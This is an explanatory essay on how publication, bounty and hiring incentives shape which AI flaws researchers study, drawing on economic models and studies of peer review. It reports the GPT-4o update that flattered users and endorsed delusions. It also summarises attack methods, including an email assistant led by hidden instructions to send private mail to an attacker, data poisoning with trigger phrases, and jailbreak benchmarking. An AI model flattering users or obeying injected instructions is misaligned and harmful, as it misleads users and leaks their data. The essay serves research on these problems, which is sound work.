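# How career and hiring incentives shape which AI vulnerabilities researchers study

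## AI vulnerabilities and the people who look for them

An AI vulnerability is a flaw that makes an artificial intelligence system behave in ways its developer or users would want to prevent. Most research on these flaws now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a weapon, and often add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. People look for gaps in these defences, and for other faults, on behalf of universities, companies and governments, for prize money, or for fun in their spare time.

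Developers can fix only the flaws they know about, so what the people who look for flaws choose to study affects which ones get fixed. Their rewards are publications, bounty payments, prizes, reputation and jobs. These rewards may come more easily to someone who can show a failure on a single screen than to someone who needs a year of data to establish one. That difference may influence what people choose to study, but whether it does is an empirical question.

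### Attacks and other failures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A simple example is getting a chatbot to explain how to make methamphetamine, which *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) records as one of the games early attackers played. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies likens it to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, as opposed to a single toxic remark. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks.

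A jailbreak can attract a lot of attention even if its effects are limited. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and most customers waited until July to get Fable 5 back. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass was minor because it unlocked routine defensive work and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the bypass as minor. It has since drafted a severity scale with separate scores for a jailbreak's breadth and for what it adds to an attacker's existing tools.

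Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user. In January 2026, Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* described an attack on an email assistant. When a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, a message containing hidden instructions made it send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form. A few months later, Google and the security firm Forcepoint reported similar hidden instructions on live web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

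Data poisoning means planting corrupt material in a model's training data. An attacker might publish pages that pair a rare phrase with nonsense, so that a model trained on them outputs nonsense whenever the phrase appears. In October 2025, joint work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

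Someone carries out each of these attacks, and it succeeds at a particular moment. A jailbreak or a prompt injection is therefore easy to demonstrate, usually with a single transcript or recording. Many other failures are harder to demonstrate. A systemic failure is a harm that arises from the way people train, deploy or use a model at scale, with no single input that causes it and no single fix. For example, if most employers in a city screened applicants with the same model, one quirk in it could lead them all to reject the same people, a danger that researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

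A low-visibility failure shows only in long use, in aggregate data or to people with inside access. Dialect bias is an example. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English. A single answer rarely reveals such a bias, so someone has to compare many answers to find it. Dialect bias is arguably also systemic, since it comes from training rather than from any one prompt.

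### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this sort involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By the company's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users regardless of merit. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it endorsed delusions.

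OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of why an update to GPT‑4o was sycophantic. Late in training, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It also made other changes, including to how it handled memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

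Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, while complaints spread in public. By Sunday they were sure something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI missed the sycophancy partly because no test in its launch process measured it, although researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance. Evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of chat and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version liked it, but their reactions included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to produce the flattery, so a flattering model was likely to do well. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but the problem here didn't involve any. Some expert testers said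 the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and launched, a decision it later called wrong.

This is the company's own account, and it is more comfortable for a company to blame a gap in measurement than a wish to please customers. Still, the account is detailed, and the company admits a good deal in it. Failures like this are hard to report because the fault was a shift in tendency across millions of conversations, so a screenshot of one fawning reply proves little. People noticed the shift within days, probably because it was large and so many of them encountered it at once. A slower drift in the same direction might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

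### What red teaming means

OpenAI also relies on red teaming for its most capable models. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, and the term comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts that red pieces stood for the enemy in the tabletop exercise the Prussian army adopted in 1812. American analysts used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency extended the practice to computer security in the 1980s. The paper argues that red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, including its assumptions, and that AI developers have reduced it to a search for flaws in a finished model.

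By 2024 the term "red-teaming" covered so much that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, found no agreement on its scope, structure or criteria for success. The study examined six exercises, most of them by companies, and 104 research papers. Handpicked experts had half a year in some exercises, while members of the public had less than an hour in others. In one, language models attacked a language model. The aims ranged from specific risks to national security to anything a tester might consider harmful. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

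Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by whether people would agree that the output is dangerous. Sixty-nine dealt only with outputs people disagree about, such as hate speech, or bomb-making instructions that a reader could find in an encyclopedia. Nineteen dealt only with harms that nobody would accept in any context, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both, and two covered neither. The reviewers concluded that attention was skewed towards the disputed harms. They may be right, but two of their four search terms contained the word "jailbreak", so the collection was bound to include many papers on jailbreaks, and the figures are weak evidence about AI research at large.

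Practitioners still have not agreed on what red teaming means. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming. Testers at outsourcing firms described it as playing the hostile hacker, whereas one employee of a technology company stressed evaluating how systems and users react. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw the task as searching the vast space of possible prompts, and two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single exchanges, which leave out whatever develops over a long conversation.

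### Who does the looking

University researchers earn publications, citations and, if they are students, a degree. They produce much of the public work. Of the 107 red-teaming datasets and repositories that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities working with companies, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities. Companies keep much of their testing private, so the count understates their share. Academics usually reach commercial models through the same paid interface as any customer, and the cost of queries can limit large experiments. To study attacks that require access to a model's internal parameters, they use models that anyone can download. They seldom see how the public uses a product, and a fault like GPT-4o's would show up in that use.

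Bounty hunters earn money through bug bounties, which are standing offers by organisations to pay outsiders who report flaws in their systems. Each program pays only for flaws within its scope, the list of things it covers. Hunters mostly work with the released product. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. The programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons required researchers to apply and to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal their findings. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on the social network X instead, where the reward is attention.

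Hobbyists and contest players overlap a good deal. Contests offer prizes and rankings, while hobbyists get amusement and an audience and usually use the public chat window. The 28 people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 included professors, professional security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models for fun or out of curiosity, and many also worried about the harm models might do. Credit from peers mattered too. One person mentioned a post that 100,000 people had seen, and another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Apart from the professionals, most spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. The interviewers had approached the most active posters first, so people who studied slow or undramatic failures were unlikely to be in the sample.

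In-house and contracted testers earn wages or fees, and some have far better access than anyone else. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, experts sometimes worked with models without safety guardrails, and two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Contracted crowdworkers had only an ordinary interface and 30 to 50 minutes per task. Government testers also belong in this group; Davies and colleagues at AISI have worked with most of the leading developers. In return for access, the employer has a large say in what gets tested. One tester at a Chinese social media company told Ren and colleagues that the team's discussions never went beyond an assigned list of keywords. Another, at an outsourcing firm, recalled that furious managers ordered testers to stop the attacks because the managers wanted the defenders to win. The study's seventeen interviews cannot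 show how common such orders are.

### Separating reward from danger and difficulty

The testable question is whether the reward for working on a type of flaw changes how much researchers study it, after accounting for the flaw's danger and difficulty.

Counting papers or reports cannot establish whether career and hiring incentives shape which AI vulnerabilities researchers study. If studies of jailbreaks outnumbered studies of sycophancy by ten to one, researchers might have chosen jailbreaks for the citations and money. They might equally think jailbreaks are more dangerous, find them easier to measure, lack the usage data needed to study sycophancy, or just enjoy breaking things, as most of the early hobbyists evidently did.

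Some of the crowdworkers, short of time, repeatedly probed the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to incentives, and they may be right, but the easy course was also the rewarding one, so the observation cannot show whether ease or reward drove the choice. In the GPT-4o episode, the people who let the failure through were employees with full access who did not need a publication or a bounty. They had pressures of their own, but the rewards on offer to outside researchers cannot explain what they overlooked.

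Better evidence would come from cases where the reward changes while the flaw stays the same. If a company doubled its bounty for one class of flaw, or a conference started accepting a kind of paper it used to reject, we could see whether the number of people working on the problem changed. It would also help to compare flaws that carry different rewards but are equally dangerous and equally hard to find. That would require some agreement on how dangerous each flaw is, and in June 2026 the US government and Anthropic could not immediately agree on how dangerous a single jailbreak was.

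## How a researcher decides what to attack

People who look for flaws in AI systems usually have more ideas than time. One way to model how they choose is to estimate what each project would bring them for every week they spend on it:

return per week = p(M + P + R) / t

Here p is the chance of getting a result the researcher can demonstrate, and t is the number of weeks the work takes. M is money, such as a bounty or a prize. P is publication credit, and R is reputation, including the result's effect on the researcher's job prospects. M, P and R share one arbitrary scale of credit so that they can be added together.

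The formula does not include the benefit to the public. Finding a flaw that harms millions of people raises the researcher's return only if someone pays, publishes or admires the researcher more because of it. That may well happen, since reviewers and employers also care about harm, but it is not guaranteed.

For some flaws M is close to zero. Bounty programs frequently exclude content and misuse problems, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws. Organised testing also tends to keep t small. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. An exercise of that length would miss a failure that takes months to appear.

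### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| | Jailbreak | Study of a systemic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of work (t) | 2 | 26 |
| Chance of a demonstrable result (p) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Credit for a result (M + P + R) | 5 | 12 |
| Return per week | 2.0 | about 0.18 |

To match the jailbreak, the systemic study would have to earn a credit of 130, about eleven times what it earns here, even though peers in this example already value the systemic result more than twice as highly as the jailbreak. The study falls behind because it takes thirteen times as long and is half as likely to work, and peers give credit for results regardless of how long they took. A field could therefore admire work on systemic failures and still give its members good reason to avoid it.

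The gap depends heavily on t. If the systemic study took eight weeks, its return would be 0.6, and the jailbreak's would be about three times as high.

The two options also differ in risk, which can't be seen from the averages. A researcher could attempt thirteen jailbreaks in 26 weeks. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be less than one in a billion, whereas the systemic study would have a 60% chance of producing nothing. That difference matters a good deal to a doctoral student who needs a result by the end of the year.

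*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why it is hard for a scientific community to make allowances for bad luck. Peers see a researcher's results but not how hard the person worked or how risky the project was, so they can't tell whether a failure came from boldness or laziness. To encourage effort, the community has to give more credit for success than for failure, which pushes researchers towards safe projects. In the model, a planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could reward major discoveries richly enough to make people take risks, but researchers would be worse off because their livelihoods would depend more on luck. Gross and Bergstrom assume that each scientist attempts a single study. In practice, a researcher can limit the risk of a longer project by writing a jailbreak paper alongside it.

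### What happens when jailbreaks get crowded

The example assumes that nobody else is looking for jailbreaks. If n researchers split the jailbreak credit equally, each earns 2.0/n a week. At n = 11, that is about 0.18, the same as for the systemic study, so a twelfth researcher would do slightly better to study the systemic failure.

Crowding therefore limits the skew toward jailbreaks, but the skew can still be large. If researchers who study systemic failures also have to share credit, the returns from the two topics are equal when about eleven researchers study jailbreaks for every one who studies systemic failures. In a field of 120 people, that means 110 on jailbreaks and 10 on systemic failures.

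The limit is also weaker if researchers don't have to share credit. Those who find different jailbreaks in different models may each get full credit, unlike two who find the same one, and every new model is a new target. But the hundredth jailbreak paper probably impresses readers less than the first. How much crowding matters depends on which effect is stronger, and that can't be determined from the theoretical model.

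In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) model scientists who choose between continuing their usual work and incurring a fixed setup cost to join a race for a prize. Each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to their skill and resources. In one example, three scholars with resources of 10, 5 and 4 consider a prize worth 15 after allowing for the work they would give up, and entry costs 4. If the first two enter, the second can expect a third of the prize, or 5, for a net gain of 1. The third could expect only about 3.2, so they stay out. Competition therefore tends to deter people with the fewest resources first.

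A study of systemic failure may take a lot of work to start, such as negotiating access to usage data. Researchers can leave such a topic unstudied even when there is no competition, because the credit they expect doesn't justify that work.

Bergstrom and colleagues also consider problems that scientists can publish in stages. In their example, two microbiologists enter a well-rewarded first stage, but the weaker one drops out of the second when the cost of entering it rises from 5 to 6. If finding a jailbreak is the first stage and explaining why it works is the second, many AI researchers might publish attacks and leave the explanations to a few.

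### How competition can spread researchers out

Competition for credit can also be useful. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use either of two methods, and they all agree that the first is more promising. If they all choose the first, nobody tries the second, and the community fails if the first doesn't work.

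Now suppose the chemists are selfish and want a prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize. Each chemist's chance is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As the first method fills up, the second starts to look attractive, and people switch until neither group can gain by moving. If both methods respond quickly to extra workers, the number on the first method settles near

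n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

where N is the number of chemists, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method succeeds when it has plenty of people. With 100 chemists and chances of 0.5 and 0.4, about 56 choose the first method and 44 the second. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is close to 0.9. If everyone had used the first method, it would have been 0.5. The selfish chemists do much better than the high-minded ones.

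The result changes if a method needs many people before it makes much progress. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, and all 100 chemists are working on the first. With the same chances as before, and Kitcher's equations for this case, someone who switched alone would have about a 0.13% chance of the prize, compared with 0.5% for staying. Nobody switches, although the community would benefit if enough people did. Five people who switched together would each have about a 0.6% chance, so a laboratory director who could bring along a few students might be the first to switch.

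Some systemic failures may be practical to study only with a team. Studying how a model affects people over a year, for example, might require statisticians, engineers and a company's cooperation. A student working alone could be right to keep studying jailbreaks, even if a team of five could study the systemic failure well.

Kitcher's chemists, however, all want to solve the same problem, so whoever wins the prize has also done what the community needed. Jailbreaks and systemic failures are separate problems, and the credit for each may have little to do with its importance. Bergstrom and colleagues explicitly allow that scientists may gain prestige from problems of little value to society, while important ones go undervalued.

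Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, model how researchers choose among projects that differ in importance and difficulty. Researchers' choices are generally not the best for the community, even if credit matches importance and those who succeed share it equally. Giving some projects more credit than their importance warrants can correct this. So even if jailbreaks or systemic failures receive more credit than they seem to deserve, researchers may still be well distributed across projects. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that the distribution depends on institutions as well as on competition between individuals.

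### Why an attack makes a good signal

Part of R is the value of impressing an employer. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines hiring when employers cannot observe ability before they hire. Employers look instead for signals, which are achievements that applicants can choose to acquire. A signal separates able applicants from others only if it is easier for able applicants to acquire.

In Spence's main example, half the applicants could be worth 1 to the employer and the other half 2. Each unit of education costs the less able applicants 1 and the more able ones 0.5, in money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. After the cost of getting 1.5 units, a less able applicant would be left with 0.5 and a more able one with 1.25. Either would have 1 without any education, so only the more able applicants get it. The employer finds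 that educated workers are better and keeps the rule.

The education in this example teaches nothing useful. Without it, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off. In reality, sorting people into the right jobs has some value, as Spence acknowledges, but a signal can be worth far more to the person who acquires it than to society.

A jailbreak of a well-defended model could signal a researcher's skill to employers, because they can check it in minutes and a less skilled person would presumably need much longer to find one. A year-long study of bias might require at least as much ability, but an employer would have to read it carefully and trust the data. The jailbreak may therefore do more for the researcher's reputation, whether or not anyone needed to know about that flaw.

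Signals can mislead, however. Spence points out that a signal may be informative for one type of job and not for another. Skill at jailbreaking may reveal little about whether someone can design a long study. A signal also stops distinguishing candidates once it takes everyone the same effort to acquire, as might happen if automated tools made jailbreaks easy to find. Employers might still ask for a jailbreak. In another of Spence's examples, everyone acquires an uninformative qualification because anyone without it would get a lower wage.

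### How effort moves to what people can measure

Rewards can also affect unrewarded work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics replied that teachers would spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests did not measure.

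The economists' model explains why the critics might be right. A worker divides attention between two tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on the other more burdensome. If the employer can measure only one task and pays by results on it, the worker gains nothing from the other and drops it. Under a fixed wage, workers still do a certain amount because they find some work pleasant, and they don't mind how they divide it, so the employer can ask them to attend to both tasks. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is better than performance pay, even when the employer has an excellent measure of the other task.

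Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and annoying. The homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure, and a builder rushing to earn a bonus may neglect them.

Jailbreaks are easy to count, and researchers can compare attack success rates, the share of attempts in which an attack works. Nobody has an equally simple measure of slow changes in how a model treats its users. Incentive theory predicts that if a company paid its testers for each jailbreak, they would find more jailbreaks and spend less time on anything else. A new reward for finding one kind of flaw could therefore reduce work on another, even if total work increased.

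But if the two tasks help each other, the theory implies that rewarding the measured one can also encourage the unmeasured one. For example, someone who spends months attacking an AI model may learn things that make its systemic failures easier to study. The theory also assumes a single employer who sets the pay and cares about both tasks. Researchers who study AI flaws may instead answer to reviewers, bounty programs and prospective employers at once, and no one is responsible for balancing the two tasks.

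### Other reasons to study jailbreaks

Researchers might concentrate on jailbreaks even if M, P and R had no influence on them. The competing explanations differ mainly in their predictions about what would change researchers' minds.

**Tractability.** Researchers may study what they can finish. This is hard to separate from the incentive explanation because p and t both measure difficulty. If both projects in the worked example earned the same credit, the jailbreak's return would still be 26 times as high. A better method that made systemic failures quicker to study should attract researchers under either explanation. The two explanations differ in what they predict when the reward changes but the difficulty doesn't. If the credit for the systemic study rose from 12 to 130, researchers should move to it under the incentive explanation, but wait until the work got easier under the tractability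 explanation. There is some evidence that people respond to pay in ordinary software security. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google received more of the most valuable bug reports after it raised its bounties.

Researchers may pick the flaws that they think do the most harm. If so, they would respond to new evidence of harm even when the rewards stay the same, and ignore a higher bounty for a flaw they consider trivial. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, a paper on how academics choose what to study, describes interviews by Zuckerman and Cole in which scientists gave importance as one of three criteria for selecting problems. This motive is hard to isolate because evidence of harm usually raises the rewards too. After the GPT-4o flattery episode, for example, a paper on sycophancy was presumably both more useful and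 easier to publish.

Researchers can crowd onto one topic for reasons other than careerism. Kitcher imagines high-minded chemists who have no interest in the prize and all choose the same method because they agree that it is best. Researchers who sincerely agreed that jailbreaks were the greatest danger could all study them for the same reason, and perhaps concentrate on them even more than people competing for credit would.

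Without access to a company's usage data, researchers may have no chance of successfully studying some systemic failures, and then no amount of credit makes the project worthwhile. If access explains what researchers choose to study, work on such failures should grow when companies share more data, even without new rewards. Employees should also study different flaws from outsiders with the same career ambitions. Access is unlikely to explain everything, since the staff who missed GPT-4o's flattery had plenty of access to data.

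Most of the early hobbyists attacked models mainly for fun. People motivated by this kind of curiosity should keep going when the reward falls and lose interest when an attack becomes routine, even if it still pays. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* lists curiosity among scientists' motives, along with being first to a discovery, reputation, outside demand for results and, to a lesser extent, prizes, honours and salary. Curiosity may matter more to hobbyists than to professionals, so a higher bounty could attract professionals but not hobbyists.

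Testers in an organised exercise may look for whatever the organisers tell them to look for. In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues had a language model carry out 22,500 attacks on five other models. They kept the attacker and the method the same and changed only the instructions, which they adapted from real exercises. Features of the instructions, such as their length and how precisely they named a risk, predicted how often the attacks succeeded. The attacker had no career to advance, so ambition could not have produced the differences. However, the experiment measured success at finding harms that the instructions had already named, so it does not show how people choose topics for themselves. If instructions, rather than incentives, guide human testers, rewriting the instructions should change what they find even if their pay stays the same.

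These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may apply to different researchers. If only the reward changes and nobody switches topics, the incentive explanation becomes much weaker. If researchers do switch, rewards can influence what they study, but that would not prove that rewards caused the existing concentration on jailbreaks. Researchers might have chosen jailbreaks because they were quick and interesting to study, and still be willing to switch for enough money.

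## How peer review treats attack papers

For academics, much of the reward for finding a flaw is publication credit, the P in the formula above. That credit depends on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and decide whether to publish it. Computer scientists publish mainly at annual conferences. Papers on AI vulnerabilities go either to security conferences, such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), or to machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR.

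### From submission to decision

The 2027 USENIX Security conference follows a fairly typical procedure. According to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), authors in the first round had to submit anonymously by 25 August 2026 and supply their code and data or explain why they couldn't. The chairs can reject a paper immediately if it is off topic. Committee members review the rest and reject some in early October. The remaining authors get a week in November to answer criticisms. The final decision, due on 3 December, is to accept the paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that the authors make certain changes. Reviewers judge originality, relevance, scientific rigour, correctness and clarity.

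IEEE S&P accepted 253 of the 1,995 papers it received for its 2026 conference, about one in eight, according to *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a member of its committee.

Attack, defence and measurement papers all go through these steps, but they make different kinds of claim. An attack paper claims that some input makes a model fail, and one success on one model is enough to prove it. A defence paper claims that no attacker can get through, including an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs an attack around it. It must also show that the model still does its ordinary job, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

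A measurement paper reports how often something happens, for example that a chatbot flatters users in one conversation out of twenty. Reviewers have to trust the sample of conversations and the method of scoring them.

### Why reviewers distrust defences

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues write in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that an attack has to work in only one case, while a defence has to work in all of them. If a team shows that its filter stops twenty known jailbreaks, a reviewer can always ask about a twenty-first, and the team rarely has time to run new experiments before the decision. Eykholt and colleagues think that reviewers often reject defences merely because they suspect the defences can be broken.

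Eykholt and colleagues give two examples from ICLR 2020. In one, a reviewer dismissed a defence as a clever form of gradient masking, which hides the information attackers use to search for harmful inputs but makes the model no sturdier. The reviewer did not describe an attack that would work. In the other, a reviewer told the authors to test against adaptive attacks, which they had already done. When they asked how to design a stronger one, nobody answered. Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether either defence was any good.

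Reviewers have reasons for their suspicion. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used stronger, adaptive attacks to get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections whose reported attack success rates were near zero. The problem may also be getting worse. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that security questions about language models are less clearly defined than the older ones about image classifiers, on which progress was already slow.

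Peer review seems to treat attack papers more gently. Eykholt and colleagues examine one that passed review at USENIX Security 2023, in which a hospital employee fools a model that looks for improper access to patient records. The attack assumes the employee has full access to the model, which the IT department would probably control in a real hospital. Even in a weaker version of the attack, the employee has to know about 30% of a week's access log, or nearly 25,000 entries. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe 140 in a week.

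But reviewers don't always hold defences to a high standard. In a blog post, Carlini (2024) described a top conference accepting a defence paper with impossible claims, a year after it had accepted another such paper. Changing one line of code broke the newer defence, and a one-line change broke it again after each fix the authors supplied.

Eykholt and colleagues also counted accepted papers on evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to fool a model. They found 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023. They do not report how many of each the conferences received, so reviewers may have been harsher on defences or may have seen fewer of them.

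### Zhang's account of the imbalance

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, gives the fullest explanation of why attacks are easier to publish, starting with novelty. Researchers can claim a new contribution by trying a known technique on a new target, and every new model or interface is another target. After the first GPT models came out, for example, there was a surge of papers on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Many of these papers had weak evaluations. A publishable defense has to survive adaptive testing, which makes it much harder to produce.

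Zhang also says that defenses have to be evaluated more broadly than attacks. Some attacks reconstruct people's private data from the updates that their devices send while jointly training a model. These attacks work best when each update comes from a single example, and attackers may publish results from that convenient case. Defenders have to cover the realistic cases too. They may also have to show that their method does not weaken some other protection, since a change that makes a model more robust can make it leak more data.

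An attack paper also makes a better story, because it reveals a wrong assumption behind a system people trusted. A defence paper usually reports that a method withstood every attack the authors tried, and someone may break the method the following year. Zhang suspects that attacks keep their prestige longer, because readers treat them as discoveries about how systems work and defences as temporary repairs.

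Attacks can also cost less to research than defences. Researchers can extract a neural network by using fairly accessible laboratory equipment to measure physical signals from the hardware it runs on, but preventing this might require redesigned chips. University researchers are well placed to carry out the attack but poorly placed to redesign chips. Companies build defences but often keep them private, so the published record probably makes defence look scarcer than it is.

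Zhang considers two objections. The first is that a young field ought to produce more attacks, because it has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Zhang accepts this for some areas but replies that researchers have studied other areas for years, and that the gap widened as the field grew. The second is that plenty of defences exist and the hard part is getting companies to use them. Zhang largely concedes this for some areas and widens the proposal to include engineering and deployment.

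The mechanisms are plausible, but Zhang infers them mostly from comments in survey papers, without examining submissions or reviews. Zhang counts modestly more attack papers than defence papers overall, but slightly more defence papers at NeurIPS and ICLR. A defence is just as hard to prove at NeurIPS as at a security conference, so the fact that an attack has to work only once while a defence has to hold against every attack can't be the whole explanation. Zhang also excluded papers whose main contribution was a benchmark or dataset. Many measurements of systemic failures would fall into that group, so the analysis doesn't cover how reviewers treat them.

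### Jailbreak papers as a benchmark race

Rando makes a more specific complaint about jailbreaks in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post presented at ICLR in 2025. Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, a contest to classify photographs most accurately. The early jailbreak papers taught people that training a model to refuse requests did not make it refuse reliably. Later researchers found ways to compute strings of characters that worked on several models, and to have one language model attack another. In Rando's view, the field then turned to small improvements in attack success rate. A typical paper reports a 5% gain from slightly changing a method that everyone knows works on the model.

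Rando points out that researchers testing a model's robustness still use GCG, one of the first automated attacks, and ignore its slightly better successors. He contrasts this with the study of buffer overflows, a classic software flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. After a famous article explained how to exploit them, the influential work introduced fundamentally different exploits or defenses, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers on further examples.

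Rando still thinks some jailbreak papers are worth writing. A good one might break a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, or reveal a new kind of weakness. He does not count another fictional scenario, another way of encoding a request, or a small change that gets an old attack past a patch. Researchers might also study new settings, such as AI agents or models that accept images as well as text. Rando wants standards for defences to stay high, which puts him at odds with Eykholt and colleagues, who worry that too much suspicion discourages useful work.

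An experiment supports Rando's doubts about small gains. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. When the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, this attack succeeded 96.0% of the time and ranked first. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, its success rate was 2.7% and it ranked last. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

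The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. In one comparison, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat an attack based on a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 responses to work with and the story attack had one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each at most five, which also meant simplifying the rewriting attack's search, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. On a benchmark of 50 requests, a gain of five points is only two or three extra successes. Authors could easily get that from a generous scoring rule or a few more attempts, and a reviewer might not notice.

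One reply that Rando records from colleagues is that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work and tend to think theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees, but still hopes the post will make people reflect before they start. The reply matters for the incentive explanation because researchers can ignore an appeal to conscience without losing anything, whereas a rejection reduces the credit they receive.

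Other colleagues defended incremental papers, arguing that they bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but would rather those people worked on more promising problems. Some colleagues also argued that AI systems are becoming safer in practice. Rando attributes most of that progress to extra components around commercial models, which outsiders cannot inspect, and notes that people have still found some way to break every system.

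The post is an informed opinion, and Rando does not report how many jailbreak papers reviewers accept or reject. Some of the papers he complains about are preprints, which authors put online without review. Even if a conference rejected every paper on a minor jailbreak variation, the authors might still collect citations.

### What studies of reviewing have found

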